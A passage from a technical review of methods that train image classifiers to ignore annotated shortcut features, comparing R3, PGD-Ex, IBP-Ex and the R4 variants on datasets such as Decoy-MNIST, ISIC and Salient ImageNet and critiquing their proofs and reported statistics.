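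Ghitu and colleagues later tried to formalise this for IBP-Ex. For a linear model, they derive a limit, growing with $\sqrt{k}$, on the total weight that IBP-Ex can leave on $k$ irrelevant features. But they consider moving the features one at a time, while IBP-Ex bounds the effect of moving them all together. Using that stronger condition removes the $\sqrt{k}$ factor, so the linear case doesn't explain why IBP-Ex would get worse with more features. In a deep network, the looseness of the interval bounds is a more likely cause. Heo and colleagues usually set the IBP-Ex radius to the largest value at which training still converged.

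### The results of combining both

Their final proposal adds the R3 penalty to PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three of the datasets from the previous section and relative core sensitivity (higher is better) for Salient ImageNet. Decoy-MNIST here is the harder version, in which the shortcut fills half of the image. The groups are the ten digits, the two plant classes and the three kinds of skin image.

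| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| R3 | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| PGD-Ex + R3 | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
| IBP-Ex + R3 | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

On Decoy-MNIST, the combinations score nearly twice as high as either part alone. This dataset is close to the worst case in Proposition 1, since every pixel in half of the image reveals the label, and Avg-Ex does poorly on it, as expected. However, Heo and colleagues chose the training settings using validation images with misleading colours, like those in the test set, and a developer who had such images would already know a lot about the shortcut.

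The gains on real images are smaller. Adding R3 to PGD-Ex lowered the plant score from 78.5% to 76.7%, although Heo and colleagues write that the combined methods beat their parts on every dataset. On ISIC, the combinations scored 3.1 points higher than PGD-Ex and 1.0 point higher than IBP-Ex. These gains could be due to chance, since the scores are averages of three runs and those of PGD-Ex had a standard deviation of 4.3. PGD-Ex + R3 was also less accurate than the ordinary network on malignant images (70.4% against 79.6%), although R3 alone was even less accurate.

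The plant test replaces the background with its average colour. In the appendix, Heo and colleagues add random noise to the background instead. With mild noise, R3 and PGD-Ex + R3 had almost the same worst-group accuracy (66.1% and 67.2%). With the strongest noise, R3 fell to 34.8% and PGD-Ex + R3 to 50.8%, while the ordinary network scored 22.0%. This fits the idea that R3 works close to the training images and fails further away.

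On Salient ImageNet, PGD-Ex + R3 avoided most of the accuracy loss that R3 causes on its own. It scored 94.6% on unaltered images, and noise in the irrelevant regions lowered its score by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.1 for R3.

A test on ISIC shows that the models still relied to some extent on the colourful patches. Heo and colleagues took benign images with a patch and painted over it with its average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP-Ex + R3. They conclude that IBP-Ex is the more robust of the two basic methods, since its bounds cover every allowed change, while PGD-Ex's attack can miss the worst one. They may be right, but the standard deviations for PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex were about 17 points. The paper also doesn't give figures for R3 or the ordinary network, which would make the test more informative.

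Penalizing other attributions instead of the gradient also worked poorly on Decoy-MNIST. A penalty on integrated gradients reached a worst-group accuracy of 17.6%, even though integrated gradients would detect the problem in the counterexample at the start of this section. Adding PGD-Ex raised that to 62.1%, still well below PGD-Ex combined with R3. In a small vision transformer, a penalty on attention maps scored 8.1%, the same as ordinary training, while PGD-Ex reached 37.4%.

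### Why the combination helps

To explain the jump on Decoy-MNIST, Heo and colleagues measured input gradients on the training images. They report the median length of the gradient on the decoy half and the median ratio of that length to the length on the digit half.

| Training | Gradient on the decoy | Ratio of decoy to digit |
|---|---|---|
| R3 | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 |

R3 shrank the gradients on both the decoy and the digit, while IBP-Ex left a large gradient on the decoy and one about 20 times larger on the digit. Heo and colleagues argue that the two methods complement each other. They report that both gradients are small for IBP-Ex + R3, but don't give the values.

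This explanation is incomplete. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would make the gradient 100 times longer without changing any predicted label, so the ratio should matter more than the length. IBP-Ex's ratio is five times better than R3's, but the two have almost the same worst-group accuracy, so gradients at the training points are a poor measure of reliance here too.

The two loss terms probably also prevent different failures. Robust training penalises a model like $3z^2 - 2z^3$, which R3 does not, but it has little effect once the prediction is confidently correct under every allowed perturbation. Suppose the toy detector had weights of $(20, 5)$ and saw a pneumonia X-ray at $(1, 1)$ with $\kappa = 1$. The logit could never fall below 20, so the worst-case loss would be about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and this example would do almost nothing to reduce the tag's weight of 5. The tag could still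 change the prediction on a less clear X-ray. The R3 penalty in its simple form would be $25\lambda$ and would keep pushing the weight down.

The appendix gives some support to this account. With $\lambda = 1$, Heo and colleagues found that PGD-Ex + R3 had a worst-group accuracy between 91% and 96% for perturbation radii from 1 to 4, but only 30% at a radius of 0.1. With a radius of 3 and $\lambda$ reduced to 0.0001, worst-group accuracy was 57%. The method therefore needs both a large enough penalty on the gradient and perturbations large enough to alter the shortcut.

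The benefit seems to depend on how much of the image the shortcut covers. Ghitu and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, repeated the comparison on the corner-patch version of Decoy-MNIST. Worst-group accuracy was 85.4% for R3, 83.7% for IBP-Ex and 88.1% for the combination, but these differences are within the variation between runs.

In the 2026 experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, changing the input directly also worked better than penalizing attributions, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 percentage points compared with at most 1.6. The combined methods still apply their gradient penalty only at the training images, whereas R4 extends it to the inputs around them.

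## Penalising the worst attribution near each training point

R3 gives the function $3z^2 - 2z^3$ no penalty because it checks the gradient only at the training images, where $z$ is 0 or 1. Ghitu and colleagues extend the check to the inputs around each image. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

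The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the largest masked gradient at any input that differs from the training image only in its masked features, by at most $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$, the second term is R3's penalty without the square.

The mask multiplies $\xi$, so the search can brighten the hospital tag but can't alter the lungs. A large radius is therefore safe, as it was for IBP-Ex, the robust training method from the previous section.

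The slope of the cubic is $6z(1-z)$. With brightness limited to between 0 and 1, R4 starts from $z = 0$ and finds a slope of 0.54 within a distance of 0.1. Within 0.5 it finds 1.5, the steepest slope between 0 and 1.

The other counterexample, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1.5)$, is flat up to $z = 0.25$ and then has a slope of 2. With a radius of 0.1, R4 gives it no penalty either, but with a radius of 0.5 the penalty is 2. Ghitu and colleagues argue for "moderate to large" radii but don't list which they used.

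### From a small gradient to a stable output

Suppose training succeeds, and the masked gradient is no longer than $\delta^\star$ anywhere in the region that R4 covers. Move from $x$ to $x + m \odot \xi$ in a straight line, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x + t\, m \odot \xi) = \big(m \odot \nabla_x f\big)^\top \xi \;\le\; \delta^\star \epsilon$$

and the rate can't be below $-\delta^\star\epsilon$ either, so the mean value theorem gives

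$$\big|f(x + m \odot \xi) - f(x)\big| \le \delta^\star \epsilon$$

For example, turning a 4-by-4 patch from black to white moves the input by a distance of $\sqrt{16} = 4$. If the radius is at least 4 and $\delta^\star$ is 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.4. If adding the hospital tag raises the output by 1 over a distance of 1, the slope must be at least 1 somewhere along the way, and with a radius of 1, R4 will penalise that slope.

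This argument isn't in the paper. Ghitu and colleagues prove a looser limit, $\delta^\star\epsilon(1 + \frac{1}{2}\epsilon)$, as their Proposition 1, and their proof has a gap. They use a Taylor expansion whose first-order term is at most $\delta^\star\epsilon$, and they need a bound on the Hessian to limit the remainder. They write that the bound on the gradient "trivially" gives one, but a function can have a small gradient and a large Hessian. The ripple $\frac{2}{1000}\sin(1000x)$ from an earlier section has a slope of at most 2, but its second derivative reaches 2,000. The argument given here doesn't need the Hessian, so their conclusion still holds in a tighter form, even for ReLU networks, which have no second derivative at their creases.

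The bound still allows the model to rely on the shortcut to some extent. R4 changes only the masked features and leaves the rest of each training image unchanged. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is cloudiness and $x_2$ is the tag. On an X-ray with clear lungs ($x_1 = 0$), the slope along $x_2$ is zero at every tag brightness, so the penalty is zero. On an X-ray with $x_1 = 1$, adding the tag raises the output by 1. Training images with cloudy lungs would expose this, so R4 depends on the training set containing the kinds of lungs that the model will be used on later. The analysis by Ghitu and colleagues splits the output into a shortcut part and a core part, which omits any interaction between the two.

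They also don't specify which output $f$ is when there are several classes. If it is a single logit, adding the same function to every logit can hide the network's reliance on the tag, as described earlier. The bound then doesn't limit the change in the prediction, so it should apply to differences between logits.

### Sampling, gradient search and interval bounds

Computing the maximum exactly is feasible only for the smallest networks, so R4 comes in three forms, each with its own approximation. All three compare the gradient at a nearby input with the gradient at the training image $x$.

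*Rand-R4* draws $k$ random changes to the masked features, computes the gradient at each altered image and keeps the largest difference. For the cubic at $z = 0$, samples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would give 0.54, 0.96 and 1.44, so the estimate would be 1.44, a little below the true maximum of 1.5. Sampling works less well with more features. If the masked area is a 16-pixel patch, a real patch brightens all 16 pixels together, but independent random changes will rarely do so.

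*Adv-R4* searches for the worst change with gradient steps, like the attacks on heatmaps in an earlier section:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x_i} \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x_i)\|\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every masked feature by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the difference. The projection then undoes any change outside the mask or beyond the radius. Like sampling, the search can only underestimate the maximum.

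As written, the search would never leave its starting point. Ghitu and colleagues start it at $x$ itself, where the difference between the gradients is zero, its smallest possible value, so there is no useful derivative to follow. A random starting point would solve this. In ReLU networks, the search also has no direction to follow within a linear piece, unless it uses softplus as the 2019 attacks did. Differentiating a probability or the loss would also help, because the softmax is curved. The paper mentions none of these fixes, though any working implementation must use something like them.

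*Cert-R4* uses the interval bounds of Wicker and colleagues. Each masked feature may vary by $\epsilon$ in either direction, and the forward and backward passes return a lower limit $\eta^L_i$ and an upper limit $\eta^U_i$ for each entry of the gradient. Cert-R4 takes whichever limit is further from the gradient at $x$ and penalises the distance. For the two-unit ReLU function at $z = 0$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$:

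1. The input to the first unit lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its derivative can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. The input to the second lies between −2.5 and −0.5, so its derivative is 0.
3. The slope is therefore between 0 and 2.
4. The slope at $z = 0$ is 0, so the upper limit is further away and the penalty is 2.

This is the exact maximum. In deeper networks, the interval bounds are too wide, so Cert-R4 overestimates the maximum, often by a lot.

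Ghitu and colleagues count the forward and backward passes that each form needs per image. Rand-R4 needs $k$ of each, Adv-R4 needs $2k$ and Cert-R4 needs two. With $k = 10$, Rand-R4 needs 10 and Adv-R4 needs 20, so Cert-R4, the only form that can't underestimate the penalty, needs the fewest passes. These counts cover only estimating the penalty. Updating the weights also requires differentiating through the estimate.

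### The size of the gradient or its change

In the R4 loss, the penalty is the *size* of the masked gradient at the worst nearby input. The formulas for the three estimators measure its *change* from the training image. For the cubic at $z = 0$ the two are equal, because the gradient there is zero. For the toy detector $2x_1 + 5x_2$ they are very different. Its gradient on the tag is 5 everywhere, so the size is 5 and the change is 0. A developer who penalised only the change would give this detector no reason to ignore the tag. (The estimators' formulas also omit the mask on the gradient, so they would penalise changes in the gradient on the lungs as well. This may just be loose notation.)

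Adding the change to R3's penalty would keep the worst gradient small, because the gradient at a nearby input can't be larger than the gradient at $x$ plus the change between them. This may be what Ghitu and colleagues did, since they describe their aim as minimising the R3 loss and the fragility together. But when they adapt Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 to text, they use the gradient's size. They don't specify which version produced the image results, though their published code should show it.

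The penalty probably included the size of the gradient in some form, judging by the results on the corner-patch version of Decoy-MNIST. There, a network could predict the label from the patch using a linear function of the corner pixels. A penalty only on the change in the gradient would not discourage this, because a linear function has a constant gradient. Yet Cert-R4 reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.7% without weight decay, which could otherwise have discouraged reliance on the patch.

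The distinction also affects what a developer can conclude after training. Ghitu and colleagues write that if Cert-R4's upper bound is small enough, neither the prediction nor the gradient changes when the masked features do. If the bound is on the change in the gradient, only the claim about the gradient follows. For example, the toy detector's gradient never changes, but the tag affects its prediction more than anything else does.

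### The theoretical case against IBP-Ex

Ghitu and colleagues also argue that R4 should beat IBP-Ex + R3, the strongest older method in their comparison, because IBP-Ex limits only the first-order part of the output change, $\delta^\star\epsilon$, and misses the higher-order part, $\delta^\star\epsilon^2/2$. But IBP-Ex bounds the output itself, so its bounds include terms of every order. The higher-order term comes only from their proof of Proposition 1 and does not appear in the mean value argument.

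Their Proposition 2 concerns a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features. It limits the weights on those features to

$$\|w_{\text{IBP-Ex}} \odot m\| \le \frac{\sqrt{k}\,\tau}{\epsilon}, \qquad \|w_{\text{R4}} \odot m\| \le \tau$$

which makes R4 look much better when $k$ is large or $\epsilon$ is small. The previous section explained why the $\sqrt{k}$ shouldn't be there. The use of $\tau$ in both limits is a bigger mistake. In the proposition, $\tau$ is the largest change in the output within distance $\epsilon$. But R4 limits the gradient, which is a change in output *per unit of distance*.

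Suppose the only irrelevant feature is a tag with weight 5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The output changes by at most 0.5, so $\tau = 0.5$. The limit for IBP-Ex is $0.5/0.1 = 5$, which correctly matches the weight. The limit for R4 is 0.5, which is wrong, but replacing $\tau$ with the size of the gradient gives 5 for R4 too. In a linear model, limiting the output change is equivalent to limiting the gradient, so neither method has an advantage.

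A better argument for R4 is that it keeps reducing the gradient both at the training images and around them after IBP-Ex's loss has almost vanished, whereas R3 does so only at the images themselves. Experiments are needed to tell whether this makes much difference in a real network.

### Results on images

Ghitu and colleagues compared the three forms against ordinary training, R3, IBP-Ex and IBP-Ex + R3. They also tested *Smooth-R3*, which replaces the gradient in R3's penalty with SmoothGrad, to see whether a more stable attribution is enough by itself.

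Their image datasets include a new one, *Decoy-DERM*, made up of small photographs of skin lesions with a coloured patch in one corner. The patch's colour predicts the label in the training images but not in the test images. For Decoy-MNIST, they used the corner-patch version and a network with one hidden layer. For Salient ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. The last column is relative core sensitivity, for which the paper gives no spread.

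| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | ISIC | Plant | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 48.5 |
| R3 | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 51.6 |
| Smooth-R3 | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 7.1 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 61.9 ± 24.5 | 53.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 | – |
| IBP-Ex + R3 | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 | – |
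| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 68.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | – |

The clearest result is on Decoy-MNIST, where Cert-R4 beat IBP-Ex + R3 by 6.6 points and the scores hardly varied between runs. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 were only about a point ahead of IBP-Ex + R3. Cert-R4's lead on Decoy-DERM was larger but less certain.

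On ISIC, the skin-cancer dataset with real colourful patches, Rand-R4 did best and Cert-R4 scored about the same as IBP-Ex + R3. Adv-R4 scored 4 points lower than IBP-Ex + R3. Rand-R4's lead over Adv-R4 is hard to reconcile with the theory, because if the worst nearby gradient is what matters, a method that searches for it should do better than one that samples a few points at random. On Plant, however, Adv-R4 did much better than Rand-R4.

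Ghitu and colleagues report an average gain of 6% in accuracy over earlier methods. On the first four datasets, the average lead over the best older method is 6.9 points if the best form of R4 is chosen for each dataset, and 5.2 points if Cert-R4 is used every time. A developer would need test images without the shortcut to know which form to choose. Ghitu and colleagues also write that Cert-R4 was best on seven of the eight accuracy measures for these datasets, but by the means in their table it was best on six.

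Smooth-R3 did about as well as R3, so a more stable attribution wasn't enough. The cubic shows one reason. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $z = 0$, the slopes at the noisy copies are positive on one side of zero and negative on the other, so they largely cancel and average −0.06. SmoothGrad would give almost no attribution, even though the slope at $z = 0.1$ is 0.54. R4 avoids this cancellation because it takes a maximum instead of an average.

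On Salient ImageNet, Adv-R4 raised relative core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5 while accuracy stayed at 99.1%. R3 reached 51.6 and lost 3.6 points of accuracy. But the comparison leaves out PGD-Ex + R3, an older method that does run on a ResNet-18. Heo and colleagues had reported a relative core sensitivity of 65.0 for it, and their score for ordinary training was nearly the same as the one here. If the two experiments are comparable, Adv-R4 beats PGD-Ex + R3, the best older method, by about 3.5 points, and Rand-R4 scores below it.

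Cert-R4 and IBP-Ex have no score on Salient ImageNet because, as Ghitu and colleagues explain, interval bounds scale poorly to such large architectures. Depth seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. Going by the layer sizes they list, their Plant network has only seven layers but about 178 million weights, some 15 times as many as a ResNet-18. They think loose bounds and large masks limited Cert-R4's benefit even on that network.

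No one seems to have published an independent replication of R4 as of October 2026.

### Spreads that don't fit

Some of the standard deviations in the table are too large to measure variation between runs, as they appear to. In any run, the worst-group accuracy can't be higher than the average over groups. For R3 on Decoy-DERM, the worst-group accuracy is 68.3% and the average is 68.4%, so the two must have been almost equal in every run. Their standard deviations should therefore be almost the same, but they are 8.8 points for the worst group and 1.7 for the average.

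The likely explanation is that Ghitu and colleagues averaged each group's accuracy over the runs and then reported the lowest average. This hides low accuracy when the worst group changes from run to run. Suppose a network scores 60% on benign lesions and 80% on malignant ones in one run, and the reverse in the next. Both groups average 70%, so the reported worst-group accuracy would be 70%, although the worst group scored 60% both times.

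If we assume two groups and roughly normal variation, we can estimate how the worst group did in a typical run. On Decoy-DERM, R3 falls from 68% to about 62%, IBP-Ex + R3 from 70% to about 66%, and Cert-R4 from 78% to about 74%. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 hardly change because their spreads are small, so the correction favours R4 on this dataset. On Plant, Rand-R4 falls from 66% to about 45%. The spread therefore matters as much as the mean to a developer who trains one network.

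### Fragility after training

To test whether R4 works as expected from the theory, Ghitu and colleagues computed interval bounds on each trained network's gradient and measured the average distance between the upper and lower bounds, separately for the masked and core features.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST, masked | Decoy-MNIST, core | ISIC, masked | ISIC, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 497 | 332 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
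| R3 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| IBP-Ex + R3 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.9 | 39.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

On Decoy-MNIST, R3 narrowed the bounds for the patch and the digit by similar factors. Cert-R4 narrowed them much more for the patch than for the digit, so the network could still respond sharply to the digit's shape. Guidance should be selective in this way, and Cert-R4 was even more selective on Decoy-DERM (1.3 for the masked features and 454 for the core).

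The ISIC figures fit the theory much less well. Cert-R4's bounds on the masked features were twice as wide as the ordinary network's, but its worst-group accuracy was 20 points higher. Rand-R4, the most accurate method on ISIC, had even wider bounds (1.4). R3 had by far the narrowest bounds because its gradients had nearly vanished everywhere. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that it learned poorly from every part of the image.

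Narrow bounds are a poor substitute for accuracy tests, because they shrink when the logits do, and a linear model has bounds of zero width however much it relies on the patch. Wide bounds may only reflect loose interval arithmetic. For most methods on Decoy-DERM and Plant, the widths are in the thousands, which is too wide to prove anything.

### Few masks and wrong masks

Annotators are expensive, so developers often have masks for only some images, and some of those masks will be wrong. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, 2023) had already tested guidance with annotations on as few as 1% of images, and with bounding boxes that include some background. With a suitable loss, the guided models focused on the objects even when the boxes were coarse.

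Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 works with masks on 20% of the training images. On Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy stayed the same as they removed masks and collapsed only when none were left. When they removed images along with masks, it fell by less than 10% on either decoy dataset. A few masks may be enough here because the patch is always in one of four corners, and even a small sample covers all four. A hospital tag that could appear anywhere in the image would be a harder test.

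In the same experiment, R3 and IBP-Ex got worse quickly as masks became scarce, probably because the researchers also reduced their weight decay. To isolate the effect of the guidance penalty, they reduced it in proportion to the share of masks, so with masks on 20% of images, R3 had only 20% of its usual weight decay. When weight decay stayed fixed, the share of masks hardly affected the older methods. The comparison is unfair to R3 and IBP-Ex because Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset and so wasn't affected by the reduction.

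They also corrupted the masks by enlarging them, shrinking them, shifting them slightly or moving them elsewhere. Enlarged masks harmed R4 most, because R4 then penalises the network for using relevant features. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy-DERM, where the patches are larger.

Shrinking the masks made little difference, which is surprising because each patch has a single shade, so a few uncovered pixels reveal the label as well as the whole patch does. Perhaps enough intact masks remained on other images to cover those pixels. If the result is reliable, it supports using bounding boxes, because penalising only the area outside a box is equivalent to using a shrunken mask.

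Ghitu and colleagues also corrupted the masks for R3 and IBP-Ex on Decoy-MNIST. Both methods lost accuracy at almost the same rate for all four kinds of error. If their accuracy came mainly from the masks, covering part of the digit should hurt more than missing part of the patch. They again suspect weight decay is the reason. Cert-R4 did better than both methods with shrunken, shifted and misplaced masks, but slightly worse with enlarged ones, probably because its stronger penalty also suppresses the digit more.

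Based on these tests, they advise developers to prioritise the quality of masks over their quantity. That seems right for R4, though some errors are worse than others. An annotator who is unsure where the tag ends should draw the mask too small rather than too large.

None of this helps with shortcuts that no mask covers. Ghitu and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2023), who found that models often rely more on one shortcut when training suppresses another. Ghitu and colleagues regard this as a problem with finding the shortcuts rather than with the training method. That is fair, but in practice a developer has to solve both problems.

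### Weight decay and network size

According to Ghitu and colleagues, R4, unlike earlier methods, does not need weight decay to reach its best results. Their tests support this only for Cert-R4 on Decoy-MNIST, where its accuracy hardly changed with the amount of weight decay. Adv-R4's accuracy on the same dataset fell almost as much as R3's when the weight decay moved away from its best value. On Decoy-DERM, they found that weight decay and the strength of the guidance penalty were among the most important settings for every method. Too much weight decay causes training to ignore the masks.

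Cert-R4 is sensitive to the network's architecture. When Ghitu and colleagues added layers to the Decoy-MNIST network, or added or removed layers in the Decoy-DERM network, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy dropped rapidly. They think its settings may need retuning after each change, and that wider interval bounds in larger networks worsen the drop. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 were less sensitive to these changes. In some of the modified networks, such as the Decoy-MNIST network with three layers, they were up to 40% more accurate on the worst group than R3 and IBP-Ex.

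Cert-R4's gradient fragility stayed close to zero in all these networks, even where its accuracy had collapsed. The researchers read this as a trade-off between fragility and accuracy, and suggest relaxing the penalty during training. However, a network that gives every image the same output also has zero fragility, and when the interval bounds are very loose, moving towards constant output may be the easiest way to reduce the penalty.

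## Whether guided models rely on different features

Guidance can move a network's heatmap away from the hospital tag, and it can also stop the network's predictions from depending on the tag. Earlier sections gave small formulas in which only the heatmap changes. In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues tested to what extent the two changes occur together in trained networks, using shortcuts they had planted.

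### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

They pasted pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained networks to name the item. Each item had a random size, angle and position. The images contained one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background paired with the item, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In a shifted test set it matched 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten kinds of item.

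They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that had already learned from ImageNet. The mask marked every pixel outside the item as irrelevant, and it was exact because the researchers had assembled the images. They compared four additions to the training loss:

- *Sufficiency* trains the network to classify a copy of the image in which a uniform colour replaces everything except the item.
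- *Uncertainty* covers the item and trains the network to give every class the same probability.
- *Invariance* penalises the share of the input gradient that falls outside the item.
- *Alignment* rewards a heatmap for resembling the item's outline.

Sufficiency and uncertainty edit the input, while invariance and alignment constrain the attribution. Invariance is close to R3, but it penalises a share of the gradient rather than its size, so a network can't satisfy it by shrinking the whole gradient. In the toy detector $2x_1 + 5x_2$, the tag has 5/7 of the gradient, and halving both weights doesn't change that. Raising the weight on the lungs to 20 lowers the tag's share to 1/5, but erasing the tag still changes the output by 5.

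### Accuracy and foreground preference

Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shifted test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points, and uncertainty rarely helped. Sufficiency helped most with the coloured squares and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the item. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the item and so stays in the image when the background is removed. None of the four methods noticeably changed accuracy on images without a shortcut, so sufficiency's gain doesn't come simply from seeing extra training images. The main results are for the ResNet, but the transformer showed the same pattern with less room for improvement.

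Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each addition. Their main text says they report the strength with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, but an appendix says they tuned it on validation images. If they used the test set, the gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of five useless settings will usually beat the baseline by luck. The true gain from the attribution penalties would then be even smaller than 1.6 points. The ranking of the four additions would probably stay the same, since each was tried at five strengths.

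To measure reliance more directly, they showed each network images that contained only the item or only the shortcut. *Foreground preference* is the difference in accuracy:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{item only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

Foreground preference is a network's accuracy on the items minus its accuracy on the shortcuts, so a network that scores 60% on the items and 85% on the shortcuts has a preference of −25 points. The ordinary ResNet scored higher on the coloured square than on the item at every strength, but scored higher on backgrounds and tints only when they predicted the item well. Sufficiency moved the preference towards the item most reliably, for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

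This measure favours the methods that edit the input. The item-only test images look just like the ones that sufficiency trains on, so part of its gain may come from familiarity. Uncertainty likewise trains a network to give no clear answer when the item is missing, but the network could learn that and still use the coloured square whenever an item is present. Accuracy on the shifted test set is better evidence, because those images contain both the item and the square.

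A gain of 1.6 points is much smaller than R3's gain on the corner-patch version of Decoy-MNIST, where Ghitu and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy rise from 22% to 85%. The gap is partly because accuracy over all images changes less than accuracy on the worst group. Decoy-MNIST's patch also indicates the correct label in every training image, while even the 95% shortcut here is wrong in about 1,000 of the 20,000 training images, so learning the item can reduce the loss in ordinary training. Dembinsky and colleagues also fixed the weight decay in advance, and Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay explains much of R3's earlier success.

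### Heatmaps moved further than predictions

The heatmaps changed much more than the accuracy did. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average. The improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. It carried over less reliably to LIME, SHAP and *occlusion*, a method that covers one small square at a time and records the change in the output. Those three methods remove parts of the image, so they come closer to measuring reliance. If the networks had stopped using the background, the heatmaps from these methods should also have shifted toward the item.

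Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. Agreement with the mask is a reasonable sign of good behaviour in an unguided network, but a weak one after guidance.

They also tested fidelity. They replaced the pixels of each image in 20 steps of 5%, once starting with the highest-scoring pixels and once with the lowest, and checked after each step whether the prediction was still the same. A step earns a point if the prediction survives it with the lowest-scoring pixels replaced first, and loses a point if the prediction survives it with the highest-scoring pixels replaced first. The score adds up these points after multiplying those for step $i$ by the weight

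$$w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{20}\right)^3$$

The early steps therefore count most. The first has a weight of 1 and the tenth only 0.17.

Fidelity didn't rise with accuracy or plausibility. With strongly predictive backgrounds, sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference, but the fidelity score fell for all six explanation methods. With the 95% square, combining all four additions improved accuracy, foreground preference and the heatmaps, but the score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the heatmap towards the item more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

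The way the score is calculated may explain some of this. If a network relies on a small coloured square, an accurate heatmap causes the square to be removed in the first step or two and the prediction collapses, which gives a high score. A network that uses the whole item keeps its prediction for longer, so it would score lower even with a perfectly faithful heatmap.

All the attribution penalties in this experiment used the plain input gradient at the training images. Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test robust attribution, so their results don't show whether R4 changes what a network relies on. The results are consistent with the argument for R4, that a small gradient at the training images isn't enough. Running Adv-R4 on these images would be a good test, and apparently the first by anyone other than its developers.

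The evaluation heatmaps come from a single logit. If the training penalty used a single logit too, a network could also have changed its heatmap by adding the same function to every logit, which would not change any prediction.

### Chest X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already found a similar mismatch in medical images. They trained ResNet-18s to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from two sources. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test set 90% came from the other. In a second task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, and its link to the disease was reversed in the same way. The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the mask for pneumonia consisted of boxes around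 the diseased areas.

They compared R3 with four other methods. One trains on images with the pixels outside the relevant region shuffled. *ActDiff* runs the network on the original and the shuffled image and penalises differences between its internal activations. Another method adds a *discriminator*, a second network trained to identify from those activations which version the first network received, and trains the first network to make the discriminator fail. *GradMask* penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits on irrelevant pixels, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by adding the same function to both logits. The table gives AUC on the test set and the intersection over union between the gradient heatmap and the relevant region.

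| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Discriminator | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
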